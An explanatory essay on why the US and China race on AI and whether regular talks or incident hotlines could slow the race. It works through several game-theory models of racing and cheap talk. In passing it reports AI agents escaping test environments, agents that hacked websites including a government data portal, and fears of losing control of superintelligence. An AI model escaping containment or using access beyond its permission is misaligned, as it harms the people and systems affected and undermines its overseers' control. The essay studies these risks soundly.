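# Why governments race on AI, and whether regular talks can slow the race

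## The pressures to race and the case for regular talks

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips to stop Chinese companies getting round them by using data centres in other countries, as The Straits Times reported in *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia*. Three days later Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI safety in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

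The United States and China lead AI development. Each has a reason to hurry, because it fears that a rival's lead in AI would bring lasting military, economic or political harm. Each also has a reason to be careful, because it fears loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. One proposed remedy is a forum, meaning a recurring meeting or standing channel on AI risks, between governments or between experts close to them. Its supporters hope that rivals who regularly share their worries and report accidents will come to trust each other a little, and so have less reason to hurry. That hope is plausible but may be wrong, since governments can talk and still compete.

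### Racing, restraint and the security dilemma

Racing means speeding up AI development because of what a rival is doing or may do, with less caution as a result. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this passage and defines AGI as a system that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. A company that would have built the same model at the same speed without a foreign rival is not racing, so talks with a rival cannot slow it down.

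Restraint means accepting slower or more careful development when one could go faster. For example, a government shows restraint if it requires companies to test each frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) for three months before release, whether it acts alone or under an agreement. Export controls don't fit neatly as either racing or restraint, because they slow a rival without changing one's own pace. The country they target may see little difference between them and racing.

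A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe, so that both end up less secure. The November chip rule is a fair example. Its stated purpose, quoted in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) by the law firm Holland & Knight, is to prevent certain foreign actors from using American computing technology to threaten US national security. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures within days, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. An obvious option was to resume China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, because the suspension of that ban was about to expire. Trump named another drawback, telling reporters that if Americans do not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves", as KJZZ reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers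 few results* (2026). US licences do not cover chips that China designs and makes at home.

### Hotlines, notices and kinds of talks

Most proposed remedies are modest. Confidence-building measures, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test, reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons or technology, including chips and AI models. Trump and Xi agreed on one in September 2026, a channel for AI incidents, which The Straits Times describes in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

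An AI incident is an event in which an AI system malfunctions, acts outside its instructions, or is stolen or misused, causing or risking serious harm. Incident notification means promptly telling another government about such an event, without accepting blame or any duty to act. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, describes the kind of case that makes people want it: AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this is not a deliberate attack. A message within hours explaining that the agents had escaped and their owner was shutting them down might help, if the recipient believed it.

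It is less clear what should trigger such a message. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Under the definition above, the theft and the intrusion count if they could cause serious harm, and the crash counts only if an AI system helped cause it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings, but public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

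Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Official dialogue, or track 1, takes place between governments, such as the "China-US AI Dialogue" that the two presidents agreed on in September. Unofficial dialogue, or track 2, is between experts. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private American body that published the video discussion *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), runs a programme of these. Track 1.5 dialogue includes both officials and experts, for instance at a workshop where foreign ministry staff meet laboratory scientists.

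### What pushes governments to race

Armed forces want AI because it may let them act faster than an enemy. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military has pursued it for this reason. Governments also worry about economic dependence, since a rival can cut off what it supplies. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, in Business Standard, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another US think tank, that rented capacity abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. Prestige and domestic politics matter too. Trump said he was proud of US leadership in "superintelligence" (his administration's name for AI in general, though researchers keep the word for systems far more capable than people), and the Commerce Department hurried to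 look tough after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. Companies invoke the rivalry to lobby for different policies. Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, has called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", while Jensen Huang, who led the chipmaker Nvidia until November, argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. Many people, including Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, also distrust what a rival would do with powerful AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as writing that democracies need better models than China's if they are to prevail.

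A forum could affect only some of these pressures. Better knowledge of Chinese laboratories might change how much officials fear falling behind, but it will not change what Nvidia earns from a sale or how voters react to a chip rule. Officials' fear of falling behind depends heavily on how long they think a lead would last.

The frightening argument for racing, which Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, is roughly that AI systems will eventually do most of the work of AI research. Whoever gets there first would improve faster than everyone else, so a small lead would widen and the others would never catch up. The leader would then use its advantage to build weapons that can disarm opponents with little loss to itself. If this is true, finishing a few months behind could mean permanent defeat. There are decent reasons to doubt it. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist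 James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures would keep nuclear deterrents working even against superintelligence, and others who expect spies to wipe out any lead. But they also point out that a mistaken fear of a first strike can still make a state quick to attack.

### Fear of losing control

Rendall and colleagues list three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival may overtake you, the race may bring on a war, and people may lose control of the systems. Earlier arms races carried the first two dangers, but their weapons could not take control. The fear of falling behind is about relative position. A Chinese lead that harms the United States presumably does China some good, and frank conversation does not make the two countries' interests the same. Loss of control is different because the harm spreads beyond the country that caused it.

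This fear can favour restraint. A government that takes it seriously gains nothing by finishing first with a system it cannot stop. It also has a selfish interest in its rival's safety work, even without liking or trusting that rival, because an AI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would hurt Americans too. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should maintain human control over AI and had more reasons to cooperate than to compete (Guangming Online, *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete*, 2026). After returning from Shenzhen, Trump said that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", though he gave no details.

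The same fear can favour racing. If officials believe that somebody will build superintelligence soon whatever they do, and that their own laboratories are more careful than the rival's, then slowing down would leave the most dangerous step to the less careful builder. Bessent made a similar argument after Shenzhen, when he called an American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He was talking about cyberattacks, but the reasoning applies easily to loss of control. Officials in Beijing can reason the same way about American laboratories, although the two countries' laboratories cannot each be more careful than the other's.

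Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a government puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent if its own laboratories get there first and 30 per cent if the rival's do. If it holds back alone, the rival wins and the risk is 30 per cent. If it races with an even chance of winning, the risk is 20 per cent plus whatever haste adds by making both sides less careful. Racing is therefore safer than holding back alone only if haste adds less than 10 points. If haste adds 15, the risk in a race is 35 per cent, and the government would do better to hold back, even by its own estimate of the rival. If both held back and each still had an even chance of being first, the risk would be 20 per cent, which is lower than in a race if haste adds any risk at all. So the choice depends largely on how careless the rival really is and how much risk haste adds, and talks could in principle correct a wrong estimate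 of either.

All this assumes that somebody can control such a system. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion largely by that question. People who hold the dominance doctrine think the builders will keep control. Those who hold what the paper calls the extinction doctrine expect AI to advance about as fast and become about as powerful, but they think nobody is on course to keep control of it, so they see reason to stop the race rather than win it. Under a third view, the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many human tasks but produces neither a decisive weapon nor a catastrophe. That leaves less reason to fear either outcome, and countries compete mostly for ordinary economic advantage.

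Many experts don't commit to any one of the three positions, and people inside the same company can disagree. Three months after Zuckerberg's call for acceleration, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

Most officials may not feel this fear strongly enough for it to matter. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which would leave little to counter the fear of falling behind. Incidents involving AI may change their minds. For example, the US company OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

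### The argument for forums

The case for regular talks comes apart into four claims:

1. Governments race partly from fear of falling behind.
2. That fear rests partly on uncertainty about the rival.
3. Regular exchange reduces the uncertainty, or makes the shared danger clearer.
4. Governments then act differently.

Calming governments' fears would change little if profit and prestige account for nearly all of the race's speed. But Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, while in the United States the story of a race has taken hold. If they are right, some of the American fear is about a contest that China has not fully entered, a mistake that talks might correct.

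Governments are plausibly uncertain about their rivals' AI capabilities. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note, and assessments of what a model can do are imprecise and often inaccurate, so two governments can reach different conclusions about who is ahead. This uncertainty supports the case for forums but also limits how much they can help, because a model's owner does not know exactly what it can do either and cannot share information it lacks.

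Better information about a rival's abilities may also frighten people. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, observers saw it as a major step towards closing the gap with the leading American systems, and US policymakers have since discussed restricting Chinese models, according to Business Standard.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before something goes wrong. Officials who have met before know whom to call, and repeated meetings let each side compare what the other said last year with what it then did. But the two routes in the claim require different information. To find out whether a rival is cutting corners, a government needs facts that the rival would rather keep secret, and must then decide whether they are true. To understand the shared danger, it needs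 facts about the technology, such as how an agent got out of its test environment, and sharing these probably reveals much less. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, which are the less revealing kind of information.

Judging by that week in November, the weakest part of the case for talks is the claim that governments then act differently. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, suggested that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve the talks. If so, less fear leads to more talks rather than the other way round, and a calm period with many meetings would be weak evidence that the meetings had caused the calm.

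A forum might still be worth having even if it did not slow the race. The planned emergency mechanism is meant to keep incidents and misunderstandings from growing into national security crises, and it could do that while both countries built at full speed. It was not yet working in mid-November, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China*. Preventing an accidental war would be a large success, but it would not be evidence that talks slow a race.

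No single kind of evidence covers all four claims. Researchers can use a formal model to work out whether fear would lower caution, and whether messages would help, for players with given aims and information, but the model can't show whether Trump or Xi resembles those players. Strategies, speeches and export rules are evidence about why governments race and what they did after a meeting, though officials who want bigger budgets may exaggerate their fear. Surveys and experiments are better for testing the link between uncertainty and fear, but the participants are rarely national leaders. The Cold War forums lasted long enough for historians to compare conduct before and after, which makes them the best available test of whether talking changes behaviour, although missiles are easier to count than AI. The US-China talks on AI involve the right governments and the right technology, but there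 have been too few so far to show much about conduct. Expert proposals are useful for working out what a channel would need in practice, including who would answer the phone, but they are not really evidence for any of the four claims.

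## Models of racing: how fear of a rival lowers caution

Later models of AI races often build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which is about laboratories rather than governments. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI and calculates how much safety each would give up to win.

### A race between laboratories

Each team in the model has a capability. In applying the model to companies, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes this as how quickly a firm could build the system, given its talent and money, if it took no precautions. Each team also chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works, so if the winner chose 0.7, the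 chance of disaster is 30 per cent, however careful the losers were.

A team scores 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds instead, the team scores 1 minus its "enmity". Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For a government, enmity corresponds roughly to the fear of falling behind.

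Teams' capabilities vary at random between 0 and some ceiling. If the ceiling is high, capability mostly decides the race, because dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score. If the ceiling is low, a weak but reckless team can easily beat a strong and careful one.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a ceiling of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both choose the same safety level, s. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Since a win is worth s and a loss is worth nothing, it gains s/100. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, a disaster is now one percentage point more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 1/200. The two effects balance when s is 0.5. Above that level, each team does better by cutting safety a little more, so both end up at 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50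 per cent. In general, safety equals the ceiling divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1.

A team's caution depends on what it knows about its rivals' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability is careful if it is strong and takes risks if it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the front-runner considers only the team in second place. With an enmity of 1, the runner-up gets nothing from losing, so it would drop all its precautions if that let it win. The front-runner's safety level can then be no higher than its lead, so a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3. Lower enmity allows a higher safety level, because safety equals the lead divided by enmity.

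The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for four sets of numbers:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, ceiling 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Ceiling 2 instead of 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a higher ceiling. More teams usually raise it, but not when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a large field. With a ceiling of 10 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 1.3 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

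The result on information is more surprising, and it is awkward for supporters of regular talks. In the model, the race is always safest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. Otherwise, bitter rivals are safer when each team knows only its own capabilities, while milder rivals can be safer when everyone's are known, as in the third row. Talks that showed two hostile governments they were nearly level could therefore make both less careful. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend building trust because it lowers enmity, and they admit that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

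This result may not apply to every kind of exchange, because it concerns only information about who is ahead.

 

The model assumes that every team already knows how dangerous the technology is, so it doesn't cover what happens when one laboratory tells another how an AI agent escaped from a test. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that teams were in effect ignorant of their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test results for their models, so the realistic choice is between the two right-hand columns.

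The model depends on two other assumptions. The first is that teams choose their level of safety only once, so no team can fall behind partway through and panic. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examines that situation with human players. The second is that a disaster hurts everyone equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), another race model, the risk falls only on the player who skips precautions. If that were true of AI, a government would have little selfish reason to care about a rival's safety work.

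### How much trust restraint needs

A game with two governments and two choices shows more directly how trust matters. The payoffs are invented for illustration, and higher is better. The first number in each cell is government A's payoff.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose A thinks that B will hold back with probability p. If A holds back, it gets 4 if B does too and nothing if B races, for an average of 4p. If A races, it gets 3 if B holds back and 2 if B races, for an average of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, or when p is above 2/3. A government that is 60 per cent sure its rival will hold back will therefore race, while one with the same payoffs that is 70 per cent sure will hold back. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers joint restraint but will choose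 it only if sufficiently sure that the other will too.

If the payoff of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing gives 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Restraint would be better only if p were above 2, which is impossible. Even a government that is certain of its rival's restraint gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back, so no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to a joint race.

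Fear of the rival lowers the payoff A expects from being left behind, which was 0 in the first game. If A puts it at −4, for example, and the other payoffs stay the same, the trust A needs to hold back rises from 67 to 86 per cent. A frightened government may therefore race in a stag hunt where a calmer one would not.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the US research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out which conditions produce each of the two games. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risks. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff A, and the other gets B. At equal paces each has an even chance of being first, but a country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose an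 amount c when AGI arrives, which covers harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

Accelerating raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a stag hunt, which the paper calls a coordination game.

Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country has a one-in-four chance of beating a hasty one. The gain from haste is then 0.25 × 8, or 2. If c is 1, both countries race and both end up 1 worse off than if neither had. If c is 3, joint restraint is stable once they reach it. The trust each country needs is the gain from haste divided by c, which is again 2/3 when c is 3.

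So the title gives only one of the paper's two results. Which result applies depends on whether governments think the shared damage from haste outweighs the expected gain, and the model can't determine that.

Restraint may be more useful than this model suggests, because the model assumes that the full cost c falls on both countries as soon as either accelerates. A country whose rival is racing can't reduce the danger by holding back, so it may as well race too. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their simplifications and note that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. If the second racer added more damage than it expected to gain, it would do better to hold back even if its rival was certain to race.

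They also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. In an ordinary repeated game, patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to race forever after the first betrayal, as long as they do not know which round is the last. But AGI ends this game, so a country that wins by betraying the others cannot be punished afterward. Restraint therefore depends on the payoffs the countries receive before AGI arrives.

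In the prisoner's dilemma above, c is 1. If each country fixes its pace at the start and AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving in each round, joint restraint is stable only if it earns each country at least 0.11 more per round than racing while the other holds back. If the chance is one in two, joint restraint must earn at least 1 more. The required gain rises as AGI gets closer, and it is doubtful that careful development earns more at all, since companies make money by releasing products early. The condition is easier to meet when countries can threaten to punish each other for racing. If AGI is far enough off, joint restraint then only has to earn more than a joint race.

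In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a joint race is much more dangerous than supporters of racing admit. These supporters believe that AGI is feasible soon, that it will let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who that is, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this view as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. To account for the greater danger, they lower the payoff for a joint race from 2 to 1.

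That change does not turn the game into a stag hunt. Racing while the other side holds back still has a payoff of 4, against 3 for holding back too, so each side still races whatever the other does. The game changes only if the payoff of racing alone falls, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's next argument suggests that it should. They doubt that coming first would bring domination. Domination might require a lead of many generations of AI rather than one, and such a lead is hard to get when rivals can copy or steal models. On a five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, while keeping out the most capable states requires level 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude, in effect describing a stag hunt, that racing might be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but that this certainty is implausible and that a country can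 influence what its opponent does.

They therefore disagree with a supporter of racing partly about facts, such as how easily spies can steal a model. They disagree with RAND less than the two papers' titles suggest, since both allow for a stag hunt when the dangers are large enough and the prize is small enough.

### War, loss of control and being overtaken

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use a different argument to reach the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

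The first consequence is a danger of war. A military advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it defeats that power's nuclear deterrent. A rival that expects to lose its deterrent has good reason to attack the racing state's data centres and chip factories before the system is ready, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles to try to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman argue that a racing state can avoid this risk only if its rival doesn't understand what superintelligence means, doesn't know about the project, or believes it can win the race itself. The first condition contradicts the assumption that states are well informed, and the second is unlikely because a project of this size would be very hard to hide.

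That leaves a close race. By their argument, a rival that still expects to win has less reason to attack, but in the laboratory model of Armstrong and colleagues, a narrow lead leaves the front-runner no room for safety. A wide lead allows more caution but gives the country behind more reason to strike.

Their second danger is loss of control. An advantage would be decisive only if capabilities jumped too quickly for other states to keep up, and such a jump is also likely to make control hardest. The third danger is domestic. People who controlled a system strong enough to defeat a superpower could probably also escape their own country's courts and legislature, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

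Rendall and colleagues also name war and loss of control, but their third danger is being overtaken, since only one country can win and it may not be the United States. Each danger affects the payoffs differently. The chance of being overtaken makes a joint race worth less than its supporters suppose, but it also makes restraining alone look worse, so it can push a government toward either restraint or racing. Loss of control lowers everyone's payoff, as c does in RAND's model. War can spoil the payoff of racing alone, because the country that held back may attack.

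War can also start by mistake if two governments misjudge each other's AI and each expects to win a fight. One government might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already disabled some of its defences. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would leave leaders less time to think and encourage governments to automate nuclear decisions.

*The Manhattan Trap* is most effective against people who believe in a decisive advantage, because it uses their own premises. Someone who expects a more modest lead can reject the argument but also has less reason to race. The paper's assumption that states seek only to survive is weaker, because a government that wanted to dominate others would value winning more. Katzke and Futerman also count concentration of power as a harm, but it would fall on citizens, and the leaders who decide whether to race might welcome it.

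### When disaster outweighs victory

In the laboratory model, a team with an enmity of 1 regards a disaster as no worse than its rival's success, which is a strange assumption if the disaster could be human extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that had not gone through peer review, drops this assumption. In its model, two states choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing. A race carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe can be many times the value of winning.

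A calculation with invented numbers, much cruder than the paper's, shows why this matters. Two equal countries compete. Each values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 0, and a disaster at −C. A country that pauses still has a one-in-ten chance of beating one that races.

If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5, because it gives an even chance of winning without risk. Racing gives a 76.5 per cent chance of a safe victory and a 13.5 per cent chance of disaster, so pausing is better if C is above about 2. If the rival races, racing as well gives a 42.5 per cent chance of a safe victory and a 15 per cent chance of disaster. Pausing lowers the chance of a safe victory to 10 per cent but the risk of disaster only to 13.5 per cent, so it is better only if C is above about 22.

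So a government will race if it thinks a disaster would be less than twice as bad as victory would be good. If it puts this ratio, C, between 2 and 22, it will pause if it trusts its rival enough. Above 22, it will pause even if its rival races. People who take extinction seriously may well put C above 22, and they would pause without trusting the rival. But the threshold of 22 depends on a pausing country still having some chance of winning. If it had none, its pause would not reduce the risk, and no value of C would be high enough to justify pausing while its rival races.

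Roussel and colleagues find the same three patterns, and a fourth, which they call "subversion", when one country is ahead. The leader pauses because it fears disaster, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Pre-emptive racing is most likely when the two countries are nearly level. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage. Moderate uncertainty about what it would take to build superintelligence also helps sustain a pause, because neither side can be confident of winning a sprint.

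The 15 per cent is the least reliable number because it rests on guesses about something that has never happened. Roussel and colleagues derive it from surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of the paper written for general readers by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats whether the conditions for a pause hold today as a separate question.

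### The case for racing

A lead is worth more to a government if its rival would misuse one. Supporters of racing fear above all that an authoritarian state would use AGI to entrench its rule and dominate other countries permanently. If that is likely, it is sensible to assign a low payoff to restraining alone, and reasonable for a government to demand 86 per cent certainty before it holds back.

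The laboratory model also contains an argument for getting ahead. When capabilities are public, the front-runner's safety rises with its lead. A country could race now to build a lead, then use that lead later to test carefully. This strategy is coherent, but it works only if the leader slows down and spies don't erase the lead first.

Supporters also say that safety research needs advanced models, both to study and to help with the work, so a slowdown would delay it too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant part of this but reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much safety research also consists of testing for danger, which does little good if competition keeps everyone from stopping when a test goes badly.

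The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that speed could make the world safer. Her chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals can do or where their red lines are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Getting through this period faster would leave less time for such mistakes. AGI might then help by forecasting how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

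Kreps assumes that governments can see their rivals' rough progress from published test results and the amount of computing power in use. She admits that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may lose out. A race seems likely to worsen this dilemma. In the laboratory model, seeing clearly that a rival is close also lowers caution. The two arguments do not quite contradict each other, because Kreps worries about misjudged intentions and wars, while Armstrong and colleagues worry about accidents. Better information could reduce the first risk and increase the second.

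Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replies in the same volume that competition already makes companies cut corners. He writes that outside experts now get days or weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that allowed weaker safeguards if competitors weakened theirs. Brundage concedes that better testing methods explain part of the change. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to right, the murky period will be short anyway and a race would bring little extra clarity.

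### Payoffs nobody has measured

All the payoffs in these models are assumptions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values. The order determines which game the countries are playing, but how much trust they need also depends on the values. In the first illustrative game, lowering the payoff of a joint race from 2 to 1 leaves the order unchanged but cuts the required trust from 67 to 50 per cent.

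The models also treat each country as one player. RAND's model assumes that governments guide what their companies do, but a laboratory may race against another in the same city. In that case, a promise between presidents would do little unless both governments could enforce it at home.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the risks and rewards in the same way. Suppose instead that one government values racing alone at 5 and the other values it at 3. The first believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it will race whatever the other does. The second would hold back if it trusted the first to do the same, but if it knows how the first one thinks, it will race as well.

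## Models of communication: when talking can reduce a race

In the stag hunt example, government A holds back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will too. Talks could make A surer that B will hold back, or they could reduce how sure A needs to be.

If B's officials convince A that they mean to hold back, A's estimate of the chance that B will do so may rise above two-thirds, and A will then hold back as well.

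Evidence of danger changes the payoffs instead. Suppose B explains how its agents got out of a test environment, and A decides that racing is worse than it had thought. The payoff of racing alone falls from 3 to 2, and the payoff of racing together falls from 2 to 1. Racing now gives A an average of 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, while holding back still gives 4p. Holding back is better when p is above 1/3, so a government that is only 40 per cent sure that its rival will hold back will do so too.

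This assumes that holding back alone is still worth 0. If B's haste could cause a disaster that also reaches A, the payoff for holding back alone should fall too. Setting it at −1 raises the threshold to 1/2, still lower than 2/3. Both governments also have to believe the evidence. If only A does, B still needs to be two-thirds sure, and A has to allow for that.

Evidence of danger can also help where promises can't. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the game, the payoff for racing alone was 5, so A would race however much it trusted B. If evidence cut that payoff to 3, the game would be a stag hunt again, and A would have a reason to care what B intended. Roussel and colleagues note that the effect depends on how dangerous leaders think AI is, whether or not they are right.

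### Why rivals hide what they know

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why sensible governments fight when both would do better to settle. In his example, two states dispute $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost it $20, so war is worth $30 to each. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better than fighting. But if each is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy both.

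Fearon argues that rational governments with the same facts should reach the same estimate of who would win. If they disagree, at least one must know something that the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but a government may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it so that the enemy cannot prepare. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at about even. Japan could not correct the mistake because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and proof would have revealed Japan's plan of attack.

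Fearon also models what happens when a state can announce which interests it would fight for before a rival decides how much to take. If one announcement reliably made the rival take less, every state would make it, including those that did not intend to fight, so the rival would learn nothing from it. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary wrote that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia.

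Governments have similar temptations to mislead each other about AI. One that is ahead might overstate its lead to discourage a rival, or understate it to avoid provoking an attack. But two governments that would both prefer restraint have more reason to tell each other the truth than the states in Fearon's model, which are dividing up something they both want.

### When cheap talk works

Game theorists use "cheap talk" to mean messages that have no direct consequences for the sender and bind nobody. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that cheap talk can sometimes make an arms race unlikely when it would otherwise be certain.

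In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building, which may be financial or political, but not the other's. Being unarmed against an armed rival is worse than paying even the highest cost. A few governments have such low costs that they would build even if they were sure the rival would not. All the others would prefer that nobody built.

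This example uses invented numbers to show how a race starts. Governments' costs of building a weapon are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A government without the weapon loses 1.5 if its rival has it, and a government that alone has the weapon gains 0.01. The 1 per cent of governments with costs below 0.01 will therefore build whatever their rivals do. The risk of facing one of them leads governments with costs up to about 0.025 to build in self-defence, so the share that builds rises to 2.5 per cent. The larger risk draws in governments with costs up to 0.047, then 0.08, and so on until everyone builds, although 99 per cent would have preferred that nobody did.

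Baliga and Sjöström then let each government call itself a dove or a hawk before it decides. For the same numbers, their equations give three kinds of government:

| Kind of government | Share | Message | If the rival says "dove" | If the rival says "hawk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (high cost) | 82% | Dove | Does not build | Builds |
| Fairly tough (lower cost) | 8% | Hawk | Builds | Does not build |
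| Very tough (lowest cost) | 10% | Dove | Builds | Builds |

The messages carry information because no government gains by sending a different one. A very tough government says "dove" because it wants its rival unarmed. If it says "dove", 82 per cent of rivals will not build, compared with 8 per cent if it says "hawk". A normal government also says "dove", because "hawk" would start a race with almost any rival. A fairly tough government mainly wants to know what its rival will do. If it said "dove" and didn't build, it would have a one-in-ten chance of being unarmed against a very tough rival. It says "hawk" because it can then match its rival every time.

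Talk stops the panic because the fairly tough governments identify themselves. Without talk, fear spreads through them from the very tough governments to the normal ones. With talk, a normal government that hears "dove" faces an 11 per cent chance that the rival will build anyway, a risk it is willing to take.

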